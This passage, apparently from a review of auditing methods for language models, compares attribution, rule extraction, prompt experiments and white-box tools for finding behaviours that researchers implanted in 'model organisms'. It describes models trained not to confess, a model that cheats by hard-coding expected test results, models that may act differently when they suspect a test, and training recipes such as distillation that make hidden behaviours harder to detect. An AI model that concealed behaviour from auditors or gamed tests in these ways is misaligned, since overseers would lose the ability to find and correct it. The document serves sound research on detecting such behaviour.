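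The attribution methods produce heat maps, which show how strongly each part of an image influenced the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for dog breeds, with the tag as the artefact:

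| Heat maps compared | A high score means | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag-reliant model on tagged images, and the tag alone | the method finds a known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag-reliant and normal models, both on untagged images | the reliance is hard to notice | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Tag-reliant and normal models, both on tagged images | false alarms are likely | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
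| Normal model on tagged images, and the tag alone | the method raises a false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The first and last rows are almost the same. The gradient method even highlighted the tag slightly better in the model that ignored it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. On the hand X-rays, the scores were further apart (0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients), but there were still false alarms. Blur was harder still to detect, and none of the methods reliably revealed it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

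The second row is weaker evidence against the methods than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. On their scale, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two models on untagged images, so those methods did show a difference between the models. But an auditor usually has only one model, with no normal copy to compare it with.

In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and influence ranking lists the training images that most affected the prediction.

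| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Artefact-reliant model, no warning | Artefact-reliant model, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned about possible false cues and used TCAV rejected the defective model. The warning also lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, both among people who used TCAV and among people who saw no explanation.

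### The information may be there without being visible

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. They built an ideal heat map, which highlights exactly the right area, and a useless one made of random noise. On the measure for known cues, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so a useless method can look nearly perfect if its score is seen alone.

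Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier:

1. Train 100 image models that rely on an artefact and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the score, and 0.5 means that it found no useful information.

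Random heat maps now score 0.51, as they should. Integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and at least 0.98 on another. On the second set, the classifier was almost always right even for images that had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class, although a person looking at those heat maps would see nothing unusual.

So the explanations did contain evidence of the problem, even though people couldn't see it. This counts against the claim that the methods carry no information about unknown cues, but it doesn't help an auditor much. The classifier learned from 140 models of known status, half of which relied on the same artefact as the models in the test. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. An auditor with one model and an unfamiliar behaviour has no such training set.

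### Preferences built into the methods

A method can also raise false alarms because it favours certain words or positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured this in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They trained text classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They then ran six attribution methods, including versions of SHAP and LIME, and recorded which token each ranked highest. Over many texts, an unbiased method should pick all 20 positions about equally often.

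The gradient method strongly favoured the start of the text when explaining ModernBERT, a recent version of BERT, on sequences of full stops and commas. It scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (the maximum distance from an even spread), while SHAP scored 0.26 and LIME 0.07. ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias than BERT's on average, but more bias towards particular tokens.

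Some of this bias may come from the classifiers, which could actually react more to the first token even though doing so is useless. But the six methods gave different results for the same classifiers, so at least part of the bias must come from the methods.

Kamp and colleagues then used real sentences about cause and effect. They joined three sentences into one text and included all six orders, so the sentence with the strongest signal appeared equally often in each position. Explanations of BERT still gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, especially in texts that contained no causal statement. This matters for an auditor because most texts won't contain the behaviour she is looking for.

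The method that disagreed most with the others was usually also the most biased. For position bias, this was true in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset. Auditors may still have reason to keep such a method, because in the shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, a version of the gradient method was the best choice for BERT on both two-token shortcuts. A method can apparently find a strong cue even if it is biased towards a particular position when there is no such cue.

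The eleven topic scores have no word order, so these particular biases don't carry over to RuleSHAP, but the same experimental design would work. One could shuffle the answers among the topics, so that no real link remains, and then run RuleSHAP. Any rule it returned would be a false alarm. Sovrano doesn't report such a test.

Developers can also deliberately build models that mislead explanation methods based on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP.

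### Rules from models without an implant

Sovrano does report a run with no hidden instruction. RuleSHAP analysed the models' ordinary answers, and Sovrano summarised the top five rules for each response score. The main patterns were:

| Model | Patterns |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Common topics get longer and easier answers. Positive topics get more positive ones. |
| GPT-4o mini | Common topics get easier answers and controversial topics harder ones. Positive topics get more positive ones. |
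| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Technical, dense or interdisciplinary topics get harder answers. Technical topics with little controversy get less subjective ones. |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common topics get easier answers and controversial topics harder ones. Dense, uncommon or negative topics get more subjective ones. |

Most of these are unsurprising, and some may reflect the topic more than the model's behaviour. For example, an answer about neurovascular coupling has to contain long words, which the readability formula counts.

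The GPT-4o row also complicates the test with implants, because template b1 makes answers longer for the most common topics and GPT-4o already tends to do this. A method could therefore get the direction right for this model without detecting the implant, although exact recovery would still require the planted threshold. Template b2 is a cleaner test in this respect because it gives long answers to rare topics.

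To check whether the patterns were stable, Sovrano randomly split the smaller Llama model's topics five times, each time extracting rules from one part and testing them on the other. Direction consistency, which measures how often a rule's effect had the same sign on unseen topics, was 1.00 for length and 0.96 each for readability, sentiment and subjectivity, an average of 0.97.

This is good evidence that the rules don't depend on a few unusual answers. It doesn't give a rate of false alarms, though, because a false rule can also be stable. The rival rule from the running example, "complicated and pleasant", could be one. Suppose the model really gives 2,500 characters to rare, pleasant topics and 500 to all others. Half of the pleasant topics are rare, and 90% of those are complicated, compared with 10% of the common pleasant ones.

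- Complicated, pleasant topics are rare 90% of the time, so their answers average 0.9 × 2,500 + 0.1 × 500 = 2,300 characters.
- Simple, pleasant topics are rare 10% of the time, so their answers average 700 characters.

The false rule predicts longer answers for complicated, pleasant topics, and it would get the direction of the effect right in almost any large random split. Testing it on unseen topics doesn't expose the mistake because rarity and complexity are correlated in those topics too. Predicting the direction is also easy, since a rule with the wrong cut-off or a missing condition can still get it right.

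### Steering without a comparison group

Sovrano then used some of these rules to change the smaller Llama model's answers. One rule predicted more subjective answers for topics that score at least 4 for conceptual density, at most 2 for commonality, 5 for negativity and at most 3 for neutrality. When the model was told to write about the 173 topics covered by this rule in a strictly objective tone, the average subjectivity of its answers fell from 0.53 to 0.15. Three similar tests also worked. In one, telling the model to use simple language lowered the fog index of its answers on 225 topics from 19.8 to 14.6.

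These large effects show that the model follows instructions about style, but not whether the rule is correct. Only topics covered by the rule received the instruction, so there was no comparison group. The same instruction would probably have made the answers more objective on 173 topics chosen arbitrarily, such as by the first letter of their names.

A useful comparison would apply the instruction to topics that the rule doesn't cover but whose answers are just as subjective. If their subjectivity fell equally far, the rule would only be picking out subjective answers, which the subjectivity classifier could do directly. A smaller fall on those topics still wouldn't prove that density, rarity and negativity cause the subjective tone. Testing that requires changing those properties and seeing whether the tone changes.

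The steering can still be useful. A stable correlation may be enough if the aim is only to decide in advance which topics need an extra instruction. But Sovrano calls the extracted rules "audit hypotheses" about the model, which still need targeted tests.

### Changing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests for behaviour that nobody had implanted. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

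1. Give real user prompts to a model and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have a second model look for unexpected behaviour and write a fixed yes-or-no question that detects it. The behaviour must appear in at least 30% of the answers.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new answers after each edit, and use the same question to measure how often the behaviour occurs.
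4. Have a judge rate how well the results support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The misleading names were evidently a cause of the error.

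This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across prompts, because almost nothing changed except the suspected cause. It is also cheap, at about $1.90 per investigation. A run on 4,714 prompts produced 1,408 usable investigations for Gemma, with 4,433 claims about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

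An edit can also go wrong if the agent changes two things at once, or if the edit's exact wording matters more than its meaning. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had another agent redo each edit from a short description, and about 90% of the claims held up. They trust these measured results more than the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete.

The researchers also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could help predict the results without running the edits. None helped. On Gemma, the tools changed the predictor's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One tool's descriptions mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour in most cases, but linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In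 The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a shorter account of the same work, concludes that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence".

The comparison favours prompt experiments, since every correct answer came from one. Prompt edits are less useful when no clean edit exists. For example, a model may behave well because it suspects a test, and it is very difficult to make a dangerous scenario look completely real.

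Another option is to ask the model about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models improved substantially. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the results equally well, so the improvement didn't seem to come from the models having special access to their own workings. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE to produce similar training data.

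CHIVE explains one prompt at a time, whereas a global rule covers thousands. The same idea still works for a global rule if the auditor chooses topics on which the candidate rules disagree. In the running example, "rare and pleasant" and "complicated and pleasant" make opposite predictions for two groups:

| New topics | "Rare and pleasant" | "Complicated and pleasant" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare, pleasant and simple | long answers | short answers |
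| Common, pleasant and complicated | short answers | long answers |

Such topics make up only a tenth of the pleasant ones in the earlier calculation, so a random test set contains few of them, but an auditor can search for them deliberately. If the difference is 2,000 characters, thirty topics from each group would probably settle the question. This only tests rival rules that she has thought of, and a third property that separates the same groups could still mislead her.

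### Switching off neurons

An auditor with access to the model's parameters can also intervene inside the model. Sovrano and colleagues do this with MechaRule, the method used in their 2026 study of individual activations. Their arithmetic problems use whole numbers up to 299, and the rules use conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200".

RuleSHAP first finds rules that separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong. MechaRule then replaces the activations in a group of neurons with their average values, which effectively switches the neurons off. If the group has a strong enough effect on the answers, MechaRule splits it in half and tests each half, repeating this until it reaches single neurons. Finally, RuleSHAP looks for a rule that predicts which answers change when a given neuron is off.

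| Model | Problems solved | Influential neurons | Neurons with an accurate rule on new problems | Wrong answers that switching off a neuron corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 11.7% |

In all three models, every correct answer became wrong when at least one of the influential neurons was off. This result is less impressive for GPT-J, because it solves only 2% of the problems.

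The test of single-neuron rules includes a comparison that the steering test lacked. An accurate rule must include the problems on which switching off the neuron changes the answer and exclude those on which it doesn't. If switching off a neuron damaged all arithmetic equally, that would not support a narrow rule about results between 175 and 200.

The search can miss influential neurons. For one set of correct answers from Qwen2 7B, Sovrano and colleagues also tested every candidate neuron separately. The search needed 2% as many tests and found 120 of the 160 influential neurons, including all 48 with the strongest effects. For wrong answers, it found 11 of 168. A neuron's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that it has no influence, at least for wrong answers.

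A successful test shows only that the model needs the neuron to give certain answers under these conditions. The model may need other neurons too, and a different rule might describe the same effect. The rule also predicts when switching off a neuron affects the model's answers, but doesn't describe how the model does arithmetic.

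## Tests in which the behaviour is trained into the model

In Sovrano's test, a program outside the model checks whether the trigger condition is met. This doesn't affect black-box methods like RuleSHAP, but white-box methods have no threshold to find in the model's parameters. If researchers train the behaviour into the model instead, the model has to detect the condition. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can test methods for finding it.

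A simpler way to put the trigger inside the model's view would be to write the whole rule into the prompt. Zhong and colleagues decided against this because a white-box method could then succeed by picking up the text of the rule, without recovering anything the model had learned. Instructions can also spill over into unrelated conversations. When Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models standing instructions, such as to favour Italian food, the behaviour appeared in up to 12.5% of answers to unrelated prompts. For the trained models in their main comparison, the highest figure was 1%. (Sovrano's wrapper avoids this problem by sending the instruction only when the condition holds.)

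Training can change much more about a model than the intended behaviour, and those side effects can make the behaviour easier or harder to find.

### Decision trees hidden in a small model

Each of Zhong and colleagues' 720 models makes one of three yes-or-no decisions: whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. The input has ten fields, five with two possible values, such as BMW or Toyota, and five with numerical values, such as the price. The hidden rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4, and a tree of depth 3 tests three fields on every path. There are 20 models for each combination of decision, depth and type of self-explanation (true, false or none).

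Each model was trained on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different sentence templates. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its tree on more than 95% of new inputs, in a wording it had never seen. They tested the explanation methods only on inputs where the model's answer matched the tree. If a method fails, the reason therefore can't be that the model didn't follow its rule, as may have happened in Sovrano's test.

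Each tree also had to answer "yes" for 40% to 60% of inputs. A depth-2 tree has four leaves that each cover about a quarter of the inputs, so two leaves must be "yes" and two "no". A plain "and" rule can't occur at this depth because it has only one "yes" leaf. In the remaining depth-2 trees, either one of the two fields makes no difference, or the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds.

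Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined the 80 car models that have no self-explanations. A rule with a single field exactly reproduced 10 of the 20 depth-2 trees and 2 of the 20 depth-3 trees on the 100 test inputs. The nominal depth therefore overstates how hard many of the rules are.

### From ten attributions to one rule

The test of each tool has four steps:

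1. Choose 10 of 100 inputs at random and record the model's answers.
2. Run the tool on those ten inputs.
3. Have GPT-5.1 read the ten examples and the tool's output, then write down one general rule.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to the other 90 inputs, and count how often it predicts the model's answer.

In the third step, a language model turns ten local attributions into a global explanation by guessing the rule behind them. RuleSHAP does something similar, but it fits and weights candidate rules on thousands of rows.

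The gradient tool starts from the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no",

$$\Delta(x)=\operatorname{logit}_{\text{yes}}(x)-\operatorname{logit}_{\text{no}}(x)$$

and measures how strongly it reacts to a small change in the numerical representation $e_t$ of each token:

$$s_t(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\Delta(x)}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert_2$$

Each token's score is the length of its gradient, the version that worked for BERT in the shortcut tests. A field's importance is the sum of its tokens' scores. Relevance patching works in much the same way, but changes the rules for tracing influence back through the network.

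One language model was trained to follow a hidden rule of buying any used car. For a used white BMW from 2016, relevance patching gave the car's condition a score of 7.85, its price 6.82, its year 4.80 and its colour 0.91. Condition, the correct field, scored only slightly higher than price. GPT-5.1 receives ten such lists and their average, so a field that scores almost as high as the correct one for one car may be further behind across all ten.

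The other white-box tools don't measure influence on the answer so directly:

- The logit lens translates the model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict.
- A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features with short descriptions, such as "car brands and models". The version in the main comparison ranks these features by gradient.
- Circuit tracing draws a graph of how such features influence each other and the output.

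### A limit on what a look inside can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how much any white-box tool can improve these predictions. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ any explanation the model gives of itself, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Call the best possible accuracy $A_0$ without the tool's output and $A_1$ with it. The gain from the tool is never negative, and it has a ceiling:

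$$A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the output only repeats what the examples reveal, both $I$ and the gain are zero.

The gain can't be negative because an ideal predictor can ignore the tool. If the predictor assigns probability $\eta$ to "yes", it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$. The tool can help only by changing $\eta$, and Pinsker's inequality limits that change, and therefore the gain, by the amount of information the tool provides.

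Suppose the ten examples leave two equally likely rules, which disagree on 20% of inputs. Without a tool, the best accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A tool that reveals the right rule raises it to 100%. The information is 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14, so the bound allows a gain of up to 26 percentage points, while the actual gain is 10. The bound is loose, but it explains why the auditor must have the same examples and self-explanation with and without the tool. Otherwise, a white-box tool could get credit for something the auditor could have learned by asking the model.

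GPT-5.1 is not an ideal predictor, though. Extra material can make its predictions worse, and a hint can improve them even if the hint's content could be inferred from the ten examples. A gain in the experiment therefore doesn't prove that the tool supplied new information.

### What the tools added

These results are for models not trained to explain themselves, averaged over the three decisions. The last column is an F1 score for the fields named in the rule, which combines the share of those fields that are right with the share of all right fields that the rule includes. A field counts as right only if changing it alone changes the model's answer more than 1% of the time, so fields that make no difference in the tree don't count.

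| Information for the rule writer | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average accuracy | Right fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples and relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Examples and gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Examples only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
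| Examples and logit lens | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Only the two gradient-based tools helped reliably, and they helped much more with naming the fields than with predicting answers.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from making better use of the ten examples. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It uses no information from inside the model, yet its accuracy was 77.1%, close to the 77.9% for gradients. Unlike GPT-5.1, the program has the rule's form, a shallow tree, built in. But it scored only 68.0% for naming the right fields, well below relevance patching, so the evidence that gradients add information is much stronger for identifying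 fields than for accuracy.

At depth 4, all the methods do poorly. Random guessing would score about 50%, and copying the answer of the most similar example scores 59.0%, slightly more than gradients. A tree of this depth has 16 leaves, and ten random examples reach only about half of them, so even someone who knew all four fields would have to guess the answers for the other leaves. Relevance patching still identifies some fields. About 81% of the fields GPT-5.1 names when using it are right, but the rule includes only 46% of the fields that matter.

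The low scores also reflect bad guesses by GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best single-field rule would predict each car model. Its accuracy averages 100%, 83%, 80% and 71% for the four depths, or 83% overall, compared with about 81% for the full procedure with relevance patching on the same models. The comparison slightly favours the single-field rule, because they chose it after seeing all 100 answers. Still, one well-chosen field would have done at least as well as the rules GPT-5.1 wrote.

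An explanation can also score well on prediction and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues ran relevance patching five times on the same depth-3 model, whose tree uses fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The extracted rules had accuracies of 76%, 87%, 47%, 57% and 77%. None of the five was correct, and the most accurate one relied partly on the car's price, which the tree doesn't use. On a depth-1 model, all five runs found the correct rule. An auditor who runs the method only once can't tell how much of a complicated rule a second run would reproduce.

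White-box access helps most when examples are scarce. With three examples, relevance patching led by about ten percentage points on models that had either no self-explanations or false ones. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50. Sovrano's methods work with thousands of answers, so these results don't show that gradients would add much to them.

The prompt for GPT-5.1 was not the main obstacle either. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours and roughly $600 improving the procedure. The agent started with a combination of plain gradients and the models' own explanations that was 78.0% accurate. After 78 experiments, its final version reached 82.7% on the car models, against 80.7% for relevance patching alone. The scores for right fields were 85.0% and 80.1%, respectively. The agent adopted relevance patching within minutes, and the later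 improvements came mostly from better prompts and automatically generated candidate rules. It found no new source of information inside the model that worked better than gradients.

### When the model explains itself

Zhong and colleagues get an explanation from a model by starting its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then letting it continue for ten tokens. A third of the models had learned to give true reasons after "because". Another third had learned to give reasons from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

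| Information for the rule writer | No training in explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

If the model's explanations of its outputs are accurate, asking for them works at least as well as examining its internals. But each explanation gives only the conditions that applied to one input, so ten accurate explanations from a model trained on a depth-4 decision tree leave many branches unseen.

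False explanations lowered accuracy by only about two points compared with the examples alone, probably because the examples contradict many of the false reasons. They harmed the stated rule more, lowering its score for right fields from 64.2% to 56.2%. GPT-5.1 included a given field from the false tree 21.8% of the time, whereas the rate would have been 15.2% if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the irrelevant fields.

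Relevance patching has only a small lead over the other tools, but its accuracy is nearly the same in all three columns of the table. This makes it more useful to an auditor, who doesn't know which column applies to her model.

### Why gradients helped

A tool can fail because it contains no useful signal or because GPT-5.1 can't use the signal. To separate these causes, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gives the fields, without involving GPT-5.1. Across the 80 car models, they calculated how much of the variation in scores depends on which field is scored, how much more depends on the field's value, and how much more depends on whether the field is in the hidden rule.

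| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the distinctive autoencoder features mostly reflect the subject of the prompt. The model has to represent the brand to read a sentence about a BMW, so a feature labelled "BMW brand" is active whether or not the brand affects the model's decision. A gradient measures the effect of a change on the answer, so a field that the decision ignores tends to get a low score. Passing the gradients through the autoencoder's features loses this information, as the last row shows.

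The average scores also suggest why relevance patching is better than plain gradients at naming fields. With plain gradients, colour averages 25.8 in models that use it, while price averages 45.6 in models that don't use it, so an auditor looking at a single model could easily conclude that price mattered more. With relevance patching, the lowest average for any field in use is 7.7 and the highest for any unused field is 7.3, so the averages no longer overlap. Part of the problem with plain gradients may be that the tool adds up the scores for each token in a field, and a price takes up more tokens than a colour.

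This is encouraging for feature attribution, within limits. Zhong and colleagues name each field in the input, and Sovrano likewise supplies the topic scores. The tests therefore don't show whether gradient methods could detect a trigger that the input doesn't state in words, such as how common a topic is.

### Did training spoil the test subjects?

Wang and colleagues suspected that training had damaged these models, because a model trained to output only "yes" or "no" on 100,000 examples may lose other abilities. On a standard test of chat quality, the 80 car models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma. A judge model could also often tell their reasoning on maths problems from Gemma's, so they scored 47% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable.

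The original training used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy target answers. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, and kept the same hidden trees and 95% standard. The new models stayed much closer to the original Gemma in chat quality and reasoning style.

The researchers then reran nine methods on both sets of models to test whether a method's accuracy changed most for the models whose general quality had changed most. They measured quality by general knowledge, chat, reasoning style and how obviously the model's activations revealed the training topic.

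| Method | Share of the change in accuracy that quality changes explain, beyond depth | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 25% | 0.0002 |
| Circuit tracing | 16% | 0.008 |
| Relevance patching | 14% | 0.024 |
| Gradients | 1% | 0.907 |
| Examples only | 1% | 0.948 |

The results for plain gradients show no sign of depending on the damage. The link for relevance patching is weak and is not statistically significant after correcting for testing nine methods. It is also in an unexpected direction, since models whose chat quality recovered most tended to show the smallest improvements with relevance patching.

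The logit lens worked better on one depth-3 model after retraining. The brand largely determined this model's answer, but before retraining, the logit lens led GPT-5.1 to a rule based only on price in four of five runs. After retraining, the word "BMW" rose to the top of the readouts for rejected BMWs, and four of five runs gave a rule that used both brand and price. Accuracy rose from 56% to 76%. Testing only the first version would have made the logit lens look less effective.

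This analysis concerns differences between models. It doesn't establish that gradients were equally accurate on average before and after retraining. Wang and colleagues also stress that their evidence is correlational.

Wang and colleagues also show that such correlations can mislead. Among the original car models, the more capable ones were easier to explain, even from the ten examples alone. Their capability can't have been the cause, because ten correct examples look the same however well the model chats. The correlation arose because simpler trees are easier to recover and do less damage when researchers train them in. It disappeared once Wang and colleagues accounted for this. They noticed the problem because they had included a method that doesn't use the model's internals.

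### The same behaviour from seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues made training the main subject of their experiment. They built 61 models from two small base models, with three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven recipes for each behaviour:

- supervised training on example conversations, with or without unrelated text mixed in
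- supervised training on invented documents that describe or assume the behaviour, again with or without unrelated text
- DPO on preferred and rejected answers, with or without unrelated text
- "integrated" DPO, which changes or adds less than 2.5% of the data in a base model's normal training

The researchers adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often under every recipe. They looked for the behaviours with tools that read or alter activations, including the logit lens and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). They didn't test feature attribution or rule extraction.

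How easily the tools found a behaviour still depended strongly on the recipe. Integrated DPO often produced the models in which the behaviour was hardest to find. The ranking of the other recipes varied between behaviours and sometimes between base models. Mixing in unrelated text, which should have hidden the behaviour better, made little difference to the oracles' accuracy in four of eight comparisons, lowered it in two and raised it in two.

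The largest drop in detection came from distillation. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 "student" models on the answers of "teacher" models that already showed the behaviour. Oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models, but in only 16.3% on students of trained teachers. For students whose teachers were trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers did.

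How hard a behaviour is to detect depends on the tool as well as the training recipe. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these models and found that DPO made the behaviour *easier* to see with a logit lens applied to the trained model alone, whereas the oracles in the main comparison used differences between the trained model and its predecessor.

The training method affects a black-box explanation only through the model's behaviour, so how often the behaviour occurs matters a great deal. In Szablewski and colleagues' models, the submarine behaviour appeared in roughly three quarters of answers to relevant prompts, false cake advice in somewhat under a third and the Italian preference in about an eighth. If Sovrano's instruction added 2,000 characters to only an eighth of the answers it should affect, the average effect would be 250 characters, and RuleSHAP might rank the rule below an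 ordinary tendency of the model. A test that trains in a rule for answer length should therefore report how often the model follows it.

### Larger models and an investigator that can ask questions

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a test that is closer to a real audit. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to show one of 14 behaviours, using either example conversations or invented documents. They then trained each model not to confess, in one of two ways. The milder method only showed the model good replies, while the stricter one (KTO) also penalised confessions. This gives four versions of each behaviour.

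An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could question the model freely and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct. Again, none of the tools was feature attribution or rule extraction in the sense used in Sovrano's test.

Averaged over the tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stricter training.

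Some tools may have worked because they exposed traces of the training. The most successful one had the model continue plain text instead of answering questions, and it did best on models trained on documents, which are also plain text. Another had the model write the user's side of the conversation. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it, and when it wrote the user's messages, the users said they worked at Anthropic. This pointed the investigator to the trigger, but a habit that developed gradually from varied data might not leave such traces.

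The investigator often failed to identify the behaviour even with a good clue. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. It had to work out what kind of behaviour to look for, whereas in Zhong and colleagues' test GPT-5.1 had the information that a rule connected ten named fields to a yes-or-no answer.

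### Choosing how to train the behaviour in

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models from several recipes, including distilled ones, and matching how often the behaviour appears. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO, without added chat data unless there is a specific reason for it. They also propose merging the trained model with the original:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

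Here $W$ stands for the model's parameters, and $q$ controls how much of the training remains. They tried this on medical models they had trained to use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. In one model that favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at full strength, and the model recovered some of its lost medical accuracy. At $q=0.6$ and below, the bias became too rare for the test.

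Merging might be riskier when the implanted behaviour is a decision tree. The medical model gave the biased answer in about three quarters of relevant cases, whereas Zhong and colleagues required more than 95% agreement with the hidden rule. If merging slightly weakened the tree, the model might give wrong answers near the tree's thresholds, which a rule extractor has to recover. Researchers would need to measure the model's agreement with the rule again after merging, especially near those thresholds.
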